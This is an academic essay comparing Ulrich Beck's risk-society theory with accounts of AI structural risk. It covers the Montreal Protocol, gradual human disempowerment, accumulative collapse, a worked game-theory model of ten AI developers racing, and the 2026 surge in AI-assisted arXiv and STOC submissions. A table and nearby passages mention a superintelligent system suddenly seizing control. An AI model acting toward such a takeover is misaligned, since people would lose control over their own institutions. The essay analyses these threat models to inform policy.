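The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments later tightened, is a good test because it worked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite it to show that states can control a technology's unintended effects once their leaders see that the risk is collective and that they all gain from dealing with it.

In Gill's account, the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone came from theoretical work, before anyone had noticed any damage. Consumers soon began to boycott spray cans that used CFCs as a propellant, and DuPont, the most important manufacturer, began research on substitutes. The agreement came after this research had produced results and measurements had pointed to a real loss of ozone. Governments acted even though the people most exposed to the additional ultraviolet light lived in the southern hemisphere and had little weight in international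 politics.

This case also fits Beck's theory. A successful product had an effect that nobody intended. The effect crossed borders, so no government could prevent it alone, and states built a new institution to deal with it. This matches Beck and Lau's claim that new technological risks make global cooperation necessary. In their terms, the thinner ozone layer is a first-order side effect and the treaty is a second-order one.

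Gill warns against a simple version of this reading, in which danger itself forces a society to respond. Several countries with enormous industrial hazards had done little about them. In Gill's view, the rich countries responded because they had the wealth, education, democracy and capable administrations to do so. Without these, a society can enter a vicious circle in which it ignores the early signs, the damage grows and weakens the economy, and even less money is left to address it.

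The Montreal Protocol fits both accounts, so it does little to show which is right. Climate change is a more useful comparison. Like ozone depletion, it is a side effect of industrial success that scientists warned about and that received worldwide publicity. Yet when Gill wrote in 1999, the negotiations over carbon dioxide were in serious trouble, and no climate treaty has since cut fossil fuels as the Montreal Protocol cut CFCs. Gill thinks such agreements succeed only if the technical and economic obstacles are not too high and the parties can come to see their interests similarly. Both conditions held for CFCs, but neither did for fossil fuels.

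This suggests that incentives largely decided whether the harm stopped. Two cases can't prove it, since fossil fuels are also a far larger part of the economy. Publicity mattered too. The early boycotts probably gave DuPont a commercial reason to look for substitutes, although this would need to be checked against its records. If so, the public reaction that Beck emphasizes worked by changing the incentives that writers on AI emphasize.

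The treaty is also evidence against the broadest explanations. It left private property, profit and competition in place, and the chemical companies could sell the substitutes. If the rationality of capital in general had caused the harm, the treaty shouldn't have worked. Rustin could rightly answer that the same system went on to produce other hazards, but that would explain only why there is always some hazard, not why this one arose. Beck and Lau's pessimism about older methods also looks exaggerated in this case. By Gill's account, once governments had agreed on the treaty, they could manage the problem with the familiar administrative and economic tools of environmental policy.

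All of this concerns the years after 1974. Incentives explain very little about the decades before. A state monopoly would probably have replaced ammonia with CFCs just as readily. No tax or liability rule could have included the damage in the price, because nobody knew about it. Gill argues that the market can't include such unknown costs in general, and that only a political decision can put a figure on them.

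A routine search for harm that no one suspects yet might have helped. Gill describes one for genetic engineering, which the OECD countries regulated before it had done any damage. Developers needed separate permission for laboratory work, limited field trials and sale, and the authorities based each decision on what the previous step had shown. The procedure never produced certainty. Each step raised new questions, and nearly every market approval was controversial. But it gave people a chance to discover a problem while the product was still in a few test fields.

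On its own, such a procedure would have done little about the companies that sold CFCs in 1980. They had already been warned, and a firm that stopped alone would have lost customers to its competitors. A treaty helps with that problem, but it can't ban a danger that nobody has thought of. Because the two problems need different remedies, Beck's example contains two mechanisms. In the first, nobody foresees the harm, and in the second, competition keeps firms causing it after they have been warned. The race between AI developers, whose leaders have publicly warned of the danger themselves, has the second mechanism.

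## Comparing what the harm does next: changed institutions or lasting loss of control

Most accounts of structural risk explain how competition between AI developers could end in disaster, but not what would happen afterward. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for example, trace incentives up to a war or a crash and stop there. Beck more or less begins his account of BSE when the cattle are already sick, and asks which ministry will fall as a result.

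Beck and writers on structural risk focus on different consequences because they want to explain different things. Beck wants to know how one kind of society turns into another, so a harm that left every institution unchanged would hardly interest him. Writers on structural risk want to know where danger comes from and how to reduce it, so a million deaths would matter just as much to them even if no institution changed.

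An account of AI risk that stops at the first harm can still share a mechanism with Beck's, just as an engineer can explain why a bridge fell and a historian can explain how its fall changed the building laws without disagreeing. But to find out whether the whole chain matches, we need to look at the few accounts of AI risk that continue past the first harm.

### When institutions stop needing people

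Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, describe a process they call "gradual disempowerment". They argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever had to do without people.

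If AI can do most work better or more cheaply than people, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Companies therefore replace their staff, and each replacement makes sense to the manager who makes it. As AI replaces workers, institutions lose a reason to look after people.

For example, suppose a government collects 80 of every 100 euros of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If wages and spending fall by a quarter, it loses 20 euros, so even a selfish finance minister wants people to have jobs. If AI companies' profits come to supply 90 of every 100 euros, the same fall costs the government only 2.50 euros. The minister may still care about the unemployed, but has much less financial reason to. Similarly, crowds have some power because a government has to worry that its troops will refuse orders to fire on a crowd. Crowds could lose that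 power if autonomous weapons replaced the troops, because the weapons might not refuse.

Deliberate control weakens too. Votes have force partly because those who ignore voters face consequences, and voters can't judge decisions they no longer understand.

In the next step of the argument, changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Companies that have grown rich through AI can lobby for laws that favour more of it, and those laws make them richer. *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a special place in this loop because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If AI systems produce and select most of what people read and watch, people may gradually stop wanting to resist. The paper treats social media as proof that this has started, but the research on algorithms is contested and does not support so strong a conclusion.

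At the end of the process, people can't command resources or influence what happens to them, and in the worst case they can't secure their own survival. This can happen even if no AI system seizes power and the technology advances without sudden leaps.

The loss also has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over where civilization is going. The loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A country that let software run its ministries but could return to human officials within a year would depend on AI but would not be permanently disempowered.

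### Many small disruptions and one last push

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways that harm from AI could instead lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically the action of a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

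Suppose a country can withstand any shock smaller than 10 on some scale, and a continent-wide blackout counts as 6. The country would get through the blackout. But if AI-driven fraud, unemployment and distrust each lower the country's limit by 2, and nobody repairs the damage, the limit falls to 4 and the same blackout would break the country.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined world of 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens closely. Then a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots break out. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust what they are told. Governments busy with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

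A deliberate attack sets off the collapse, but a healthier society would have survived the attack. Someone who looked only at the last step would call the collapse misuse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived the collapse of earlier civilizations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a local crisis can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weaker evidence for permanent collapse. Nobody has measured how close any society is to the point where it could no longer recover. Kasirzadeh proposes simulations and a search for early warning signs.

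### What matches Beck, and what doesn't

The central argument of Kulveit and colleagues resembles Beck's. In both, an institution does its job well and thereby weakens something that made it work. In Beck's account, the welfare state succeeded in giving people security, which loosened the family ties it had relied on. A company that automates its work also succeeds by every ordinary measure, but it ends its dependence on workers, which was one reason its success was good for people.

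Both accounts also depend on changes spreading from one institution to the next. Beck and Lau admitted that nobody had demonstrated the links across fields. The AI account's loop between economy, state and culture is also an argument about what would happen, with little measurement to support it so far.

The two accounts differ on whether people can still respond to the harm. When BSE discredited the British agriculture ministry, people used a working parliament, the press and a public inquiry to replace it. Beck's second-order side effects generally follow this pattern, in which one arrangement breaks and people argue about the next one and build it. In gradual disempowerment, people's ability to build the next arrangement declines.

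The outward signs of the two harms also differ. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend, but nobody understands the decisions any more. A sociologist using Beck's theory would look for a ministry that falls or a law that changes, and might find the institutions unchanged.

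Beck acknowledges in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* that modern societies could destroy themselves. But his theory is about what societies become under that threat, and it is of little use for understanding a society that can no longer change itself.

### Would people let it happen?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), thinks that the AI accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh both make people far too passive. He objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows a process down, such as protest, strikes, new laws and open conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks the people AI displaces may be better placed to organize than those workers were, because many are highly skilled.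 He also doubts that the process would take the same course in Europe, China and the United States, because their institutions differ so much.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar gap in the wider literature. Of the 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI that they reviewed, few considered politics or what people in society might do. But their search dates from September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published their argument.

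Jedlička slightly overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. She allows for local recoveries during the decline, and citizens in her account do resist surveillance. Their governments respond with more surveillance, so the resistance makes things worse. That can happen, but not always, and she gives no reason to expect it in general. His main point therefore stands, because by having every reaction fail, she assumes a good part of her conclusion.

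*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises the same objection more simply, by asking why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. People might notice a sudden takeover only when it was too late, but a slow process seems to leave them time to respond.

The best reply is that resistance depends on leverage that AI may remove. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by going on strike, and the strike hurt the studios because they still needed scripts. The machine-breakers lost, but the factories that replaced their trades also needed workers, and later generations could organize in them. If employers, armies and governments stopped needing people, a strike would do them little harm, and later generations would lack that leverage too.

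Laws might protect people who had lost this leverage, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that such laws would not work independently of how the AI behaves. If another AI system enforces them, the protection depends on whether that system cares about people. If the protection is a constraint built into the AI, it is a form of alignment, meaning that the designers have succeeded in making the system do what is good for people. The paper also notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

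Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can still regulate AI, so the disagreement is mainly about timing. Jedlička is convincing about the early part of the process, when people are still needed, and Kulveit and colleagues about the late part. A society that reacts early can avoid the late part. People have escaped technological traps before, but Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that escaped are still around to take comfort from this. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

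It may be difficult to react early because little would seem to change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI alone. If the assistants shape what the teams produce, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from what people value while a person still held every job and employment figures looked normal.

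### Can the prospect of disaster improve a society?

Late in his life, Beck became more hopeful about the consequences of harm. He had spent decades studying the bad side effects of good things, but in a lecture in Seoul in July 2014 he discussed how bad things can also have good side effects. The published version, *Emancipatory catastrophism* (Beck, 2015), argues that expecting a global catastrophe can push people to reform their laws, economies and habits.

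First, people expect a catastrophe that would violate something they hold sacred. This expectation causes an "anthropological shock", an experience so disturbing that it permanently changes how they see the world. Finally, in "social catharsis", they connect things they used to keep apart and begin to judge institutions by new standards.

Beck's example is Hurricane Katrina, which struck Louisiana in August 2005. The flooding hit Black residents of New Orleans especially hard. Americans had long discussed racism and ecological danger, but mostly as separate subjects. According to Beck, few people had treated floods as a matter of environmental justice before Katrina, although researchers had already documented who was most exposed to them. After the storm, scholars and activists connected the two subjects, and the idea spread to other countries.

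Beck insists that none of this happens automatically. "Carrier groups", such as activists who bear witness to other people's suffering, have to convince the public of what the threat is, who its victims are, who is responsible and what everyone else should do. Beck also hedges his conclusion, writing that climate change is an emancipatory catastrophe "so far!".

Katrina is fairly weak evidence for so large a claim. Beck shows that academics and activists began to write about floods differently, but that isn't evidence of better levees or fairer housing. He says that the expectation of reform is a fact even when reform fails at conferences and in politics. That may be true, but a new way of talking about floods is a modest result compared with that of BSE, which had ended a ministry.

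The sociologist Lorenzo Sabetta defends the idea, arguing that people find it easier to react to a danger than to plan a better society from scratch, and that the environmental movement grew out of the destruction it opposes. A forecast of disaster can also be self-defeating in Merton's sense. Sabetta even expects that the longer unsustainable practices continue, the stronger the constructive reaction will be. This can hold only while the damage is reversible and someone is able to react. He concedes that a final disaster could lead to human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it.

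Fear can also produce the wrong reform. In *Catastrophism toward opening up or closing down?*, a reply to Beck, Asayama (2014) contrasts Beck's hopeful catastrophism with an "apocalyptic" kind that encourages engineering the Earth's climate as a technical fix. Similarly, a government might be so afraid of a rival's dangerous AI system that it hurries to build its own. *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism* suggests replacing "emancipatory" with "cosmopolitan". That seems wise, since people in different countries can recognize that they share a danger without becoming freer.

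### Visible, attributable and survivable

The two AI accounts and Beck's hopeful chain from harm to reform can all be right, but about different harms. A harm has to meet three conditions to lead to reform.

The harm must be *visible*, meaning that people notice it or at least expect it. In *Living and coping with world risk society*, Beck defines risk as the anticipation of catastrophe and says that risks are "nothing at all" without images, symbols and mass media. A disaster can therefore be visible before it happens, or go unnoticed while it slowly unfolds.

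The harm must be *attributable*, so that people can connect it to something they are able to change. Beck says "organized irresponsibility" makes this difficult in modern societies. Science, business and politics each answer for part of the process that creates a danger, and none answers for the whole. As Jedlička says of layoffs, whom people blame matters more than whether AI caused them. But if people blame the wrong cause, their reforms will probably leave the actual cause in place.

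The harm must also be survivable, in the sense that people stay alive and have enough power to change their institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that learning from failure is by definition impossible after an existential catastrophe.

AI risks differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions:

| Risk | Visible? | Attributable? | Survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|
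| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Yes, at once | Yes, usually to one company | Yes, for society |
| AI displaces many workers in one profession | Mostly | Partly, since employers also cut jobs for other reasons | Yes |
| Analysts and their software fix on the same few patterns | Hardly, until they miss something important | Poorly | Usually |
| Institutions gradually stop needing people | Slowly and in pieces | Poorly, since nobody decided on the whole | People may live on without the means to respond |
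| Many disruptions lead to a collapse | The disruptions are, but their combined effect hardly is | Some of the disruptions are | The disruptions are, but the collapse may not be |
| Fear of a first strike leads to nuclear war | Only the earlier crises are, in time to help | To governments, less easily to makers of tracking technology | Perhaps not |
| A superintelligent system suddenly takes control | Perhaps only when it is too late | Probably | No |

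The first two risks are the most likely to take the course Beck describes. A fatal crash can halt a testing programme within days, as one did in Arizona. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee reform, because somebody still has to organize the pressure and a government has to be able to act on it.

The last two are hard to learn from directly, so reform has to come from warnings or near misses. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to reform without a full-scale nuclear war. It frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. People could see the crisis, knew which governments had caused it, and lived through it. A comparable near miss with AI would have to frighten governments but leave them in control.

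Gradual disempowerment may never offer such a moment, because people might hand over tasks one by one without any single day on which society nearly lost control. Visible emergencies can even distract from this process. *Policy myopia* imagines a future in which governments keep rushing to help industries that are visibly collapsing, while people's slower loss of economic power continues without much attention.

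Kasirzadeh's proposal for accumulative risks would help with part of this. She wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. These bodies could track how much of a state's revenue still depends on people's work, or test whether officials could run a service without its AI. Their reports would make the drift easier to see. But a minister would still have to decide whom to hold responsible for a change that thousands of managers had made separately, each for a good reason.

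## A worked example: ten developers in a race

We can follow both accounts through an example with invented numbers. Ten AI developers compete for a prize of 100 in each of a series of rounds, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A draw decides who gets the prize, with one ticket for each careful developer and four for each fast one.

Each round also has a 1% chance of a disaster, plus another 1% for each fast developer. If a disaster happens, all ten developers lose 60, whoever caused it. The winner still keeps the prize, and the race continues afterwards.

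### Why everyone races

A developer's average result is its share of the tickets times 100, minus the chance of disaster times 60:

- If all ten are careful, each gets 100 × 1/10 − 1% × 60 = 10 − 0.6 = 9.4.
- If one is fast, it gets 100 × 4/13 − 2% × 60 = 30.8 − 1.2 = 29.6.
- If all ten are fast, each gets 100 × 4/40 − 11% × 60 = 10 − 6.6 = 3.4.
- If one is careful and nine are fast, the careful one gets 100 × 1/37 − 10% × 60 = 2.7 − 6 = −3.3.

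More generally, if *k* of a developer's nine rivals are fast, being fast instead of careful gains it 400/(13 + 3*k*) − 100/(10 + 3*k*) − 0.6. This gain shrinks as more rivals speed up, but it never disappears:

| Fast rivals | Result if careful | Result if fast | Gain from being fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 9 | −3.3 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

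Each developer therefore goes fast whatever the others do, and all ten end up with 3.4 when they could have had 9.4. A developer that slows down alone gives up 6.7 and lowers the risk only from 11% to 10%, so the danger is structural by the single-actor test.

A worse disaster would hardly change this. A careful developer among nine fast ones still faces a 10% risk, and going fast itself adds only one percentage point. The loss would have to exceed about 730 before anyone in an all-out race had a reason to slow down, and about 2,080 before all ten stayed careful.

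Tan (2025) derives an extreme version of this result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model of two rivals, the risk is the same whichever of them deploys a powerful AI system first. Each rival therefore faces the same expected loss whether it leads or follows, so that loss does not affect its decision about whether to go first.

Developers may race even when they expect to lose by it. If each of them lost 100 in the disaster, all-out racing would bring each an average of 10 − 11 = −1. A developer that left the industry would still face a 10% risk from the other nine, for an average of −10. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race when success has a negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a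 catastrophe would hurt these firms whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win.

### The prize matters more than the shared loss

A fast developer lowers its rivals' chances of winning the prize and exposes them to more risk. Writers on structural risk usually stress the second harm, which is an externality, but here the first does more to drive the race. If each developer had to bear all the expected disaster losses that its speed causes the ten of them, which come to 1% × 600 = 6, it would still be better off being fast, by at least 7.3 − 6 = 1.3. But if the developers split the prize equally, a fast developer would gain nothing and lose 0.6, so all ten would be careful.

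*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two forces in a much more detailed model. Three labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human experts. When the labs race, this advance takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

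The contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged over both orders of removing the two forces. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead, the contest explains 44%. These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and fitted the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

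The models give different results for what happens when one developer holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution can lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In the ten-developer example, that restraint slightly backfires, because the value of being fast rises from 6.7 to 7.3 for each remaining rival. A voluntary pledge could therefore help or do nothing, depending on how the prize changes with speed.

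### When near misses put a price on speed

So far the payoffs have stayed the same, but Beck's theory suggests how they could change. Suppose several near misses frighten the public, who can trace them to fast developers. Insurers raise premiums, courts award damages, or a regulator starts charging for permits. In the example, each fast developer now pays a fixed charge every round, whether or not a disaster happens.

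With a charge of 10, five developers stay fast. Each has four fast rivals and gains 10.9 by being fast, more than the charge. A sixth would gain only 9.7, so it stays careful. The risk falls to 1% + 5% = 6%. If the charge is above about 20.2, it exceeds what even a lone fast developer would gain, so all ten are careful and the risk is 1%.

A charge below 6.7 does not change any developer's choice. This matters for testing Beck's theory. A government might react to a near miss by abolishing one agency, founding another and charging fast developers 5. A sociologist would rightly record a second-order side effect, but the risk would still be 11%.

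Developers have good reason to resent a charge of 5 or 10, because either leaves them with less than the 3.4 each gets in the unrestrained race. At 5, all ten stay fast and each is left with 3.4 − 5 = −1.6. At 10, a fast developer is left with 12.4 − 10 = 2.4 and a careful one with 0.4. At 21, all ten are careful, so nobody pays the charge and each gets 9.4. An industry might therefore have good reason to accept a charge of 21 even if it fought a smaller one.

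A lone fast developer gains 20.2 and faces a 2% chance of disaster, so a fine charged only after a disaster would have to exceed 1,000, ten times the prize, to outweigh that gain. Many companies would go bankrupt before paying that much. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up capital before deploying a system and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows.

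Tan also suggests sharing the prize through a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits from advanced AI. In the example, if the developers divide half the prize equally and draw for the rest, a developer gains at most 20.8/2 − 0.6 = 9.8 by being fast. A charge of 10 is then enough to make all ten careful.

Tan expects that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter developers from racing, because the winner still takes everything. In the example, this holds if a near miss changes only what people fear, but not if somebody uses that fear to impose a large enough charge.

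Introducing the charge late also adds risk. If it takes five rounds to introduce and all ten developers race in the meantime, the chance of at least one disaster in those rounds is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. If all ten were careful instead, the chance would be about 5%.

A much smaller charge can work about as well as a larger one if it starts earlier. Over ten rounds, the chance of disaster is 46% with a charge of 10 that applies from the start, and 47% with a charge of 21 that begins after five rounds.

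The example shows how the two accounts fit together. Writers on structural risk work out how people act under given payoffs, and Beck explains how the resulting harm can lead institutions to change those payoffs. But his theory doesn't predict the size or timing of the charge, and both matter a great deal in the example.

### What earlier race models found

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal study of AI races. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

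If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, this gives 50% for two teams and 90% for ten. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 80% for ten. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

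Making the teams' capabilities public also raises the danger. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1, it increases the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to take risks.

Openness can help in newer models where firms can react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance their technology while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, and if it is high, permanent all-out racing is no longer stable.

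This seems to contradict Tan, in whose model a larger catastrophe deters nobody. The two models differ in how much a firm can achieve by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sets the level of risk, so it can make both firms safer for a while by slowing down. In Tan's model, a firm that holds back faces the same danger from a rival that goes first. The ten developers are much closer to Tan's case, since each controls one percentage point out of eleven.

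Playing repeated rounds could also help them. Suppose all ten agree to be careful, and to race forever if anyone cheats. A developer who cheats gains 20.2 in the first round and then loses 9.4 − 3.4 = 6 in every later one. The agreement holds if developers value money in the next round at least 77% as much as money now. If they need two rounds to notice cheating, the figure rises to 88%, and with five rounds it rises to 95%. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide progress on internal models, at least when the risk is moderate.

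Trust also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms for which stopping is permanent, and each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster is certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list trust among five factors that help companies cooperate. The other four correspond to figures in the example:

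- a large shared gain if everyone cooperates (each developer gets 9.4)
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (the careful one gets −3.3)
- a small gain for a company that exploits the others' caution (the fast one gets 29.6)
- a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (each gets 3.4)

In a single round, trust alone would not help the ten developers, because a developer that is certain the other nine will be careful still does best by being fast.

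Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, much as the charge makes fast developers pay for their speed. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer such errors has lower costs and can win business from the others, so competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

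### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but could lose everything in a setback. The setback was more likely the more often that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

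Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. An unsafe choice earned 1.4 more in that round whatever the opponent did, so this advantage can't explain the pattern. Players may have wanted to keep up or to retaliate.

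The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead after two safe choices were less likely to switch to an unsafe one, but the result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The experiment always had two competitors and a prize, so it can't show how much more safely people would act without a race.

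In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game, with two to five players. The models followed very different strategies, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the game or calculating expected payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence about what a rational developer would do.

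In both experiments, a setback harms only the player who suffers it, so neither tests how players behave when one player's speed can cause a disaster that harms all of them.

### What the example leaves out

The developers' calculations leave out people outside the industry. Suppose a disaster also causes the public a loss of 2,000. The public's expected loss each round is then 220 if every developer races all-out, compared with 20 if everyone is careful. The extra 200 is twice the prize, but it gives no developer a reason to change its choice. A full account would subtract any benefit outsiders get from speed, such as a medicine arriving sooner.

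The ten developers are identical and agree about the danger, but real developers may each believe that they are the safest. Tan shows that this belief adds to a developer's incentive to race. The added incentive equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by how much safer the developer thinks it is than its rival, so it grows with the size of the loss. If a developer thinks its system is five percentage points less likely than its rival's to cause a disaster, a loss of 60 adds 3 to its incentive, and a loss of 600 adds 30.

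The example also assumes that everyone knows the risk. This assumption hardly affects the developers' choice. A developer expects to gain 7.3 from joining an all-out race if it thinks its speed adds no risk, and 6.7 if it knows that its speed adds one percentage point, so it goes fast either way. But an insurer or regulator needs to know the risk to decide what to charge. If they believe that a fast developer adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, they may see no reason to charge anything, and the race will go on as before.

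## Applying the comparison to AI cases of 2026

We can easily see why the ten developers race because their payoffs are invented. Real people seldom state their payoffs, so we have to infer the mechanism from what they did and from what happened when somebody changed the rules. How well we can do this is very different in three cases from 2026: a flood of research papers, the failure of a company that offered chatbot companions, and AI models that got into outside computer systems during security tests.

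### Twice as many papers in two years

arXiv is a free online server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. Writing for arXiv, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The papers of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

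Researchers use AI to go through large data sets, write code and design parts of experiments, and some let it write the paper, as Gault (2026) reports. arXiv permits all this if the authors disclose it and the work advances the field. But it now receives many papers that don't meet these conditions, including "thin papers of narrow scope" and single studies split into several papers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, with at most three under consideration at a time. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

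Conferences have the same problem. In computer science, a paper at a leading conference counts for about as much as a journal article does in other fields, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is among the most selective conferences. Its public list for the 2027 edition shows 1,665 submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that the 2025 and 2026 editions "had ~800 submissions". This must mean about 800 each, not 800 together, because the organizers used growth of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences to forecast 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027, and that forecast would make little sense from a base of 400.

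Submissions to STOC roughly doubled in a year. If three of the programme committee's 99 members read each paper, the number of papers per member would have risen from about 24 to about 50.

### Is it an incentive problem?

Nobody involved intended this. AI companies wanted to sell a useful tool, and authors wanted publications. The moderators' lost evenings are a side effect in Beck's sense. They are also an externality in the economic sense, because an author who submits a thin paper gets whatever credit it brings, while a volunteer moderator spends time on it.

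The incentive to publish many papers predates the technology. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) describes years of growth in papers that were just good enough for some conference to accept, many of them by students and young professors. Fortnow repeats the saying that deans can't read but can count, and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well.

AI has made the old habit of writing thin papers worse by making them much faster to produce. Suppose a careful paper takes six months and a thin one used to take three. In a year, a young researcher could write two careful papers or four thin ones. If AI cuts the time for a thin paper to two weeks, the choice is between two and about 25. A hiring committee that counts papers used to give twice as much credit for a year of thin work as for a year of careful work. It now gives about 12 times as much, although it has not changed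 how it hires. A researcher who sticks to careful work falls further behind with every rival who doesn't. Researchers compete for a professorship as the ten developers compete for the prize of 100.

The single-actor test gives a less clear result. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a "relatively small proportion of authors" submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. If Dietterich is right, much of the harm comes from identifiable people and stopping them would help, which sounds more like misuse than structural risk.

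But others might replace those people, since anybody can produce a paper in two weeks and a long list of publications would still be rewarded after arXiv had banned the worst offenders. Boboris also reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories in general. That suggests a wider change, although a few very prolific authors could also pull up an average. Comparing how many people submitted one, two or ten papers in September 2024 and in September 2026 would help show which explanation is right. If the top 1% of submitters account for most of the growth, the problem lies mainly with them. If most submitters have gone from one paper to two, the problem is structural, and banning individuals will not solve it.

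### What a proof no longer shows

Incentives explain the volume. Theorists also worry that a good paper no longer reveals much about its author, which incentives don't explain.

The STOC organizers say that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. A conference exists partly so that researchers can meet and learn from one another, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own theorem don't help with that.

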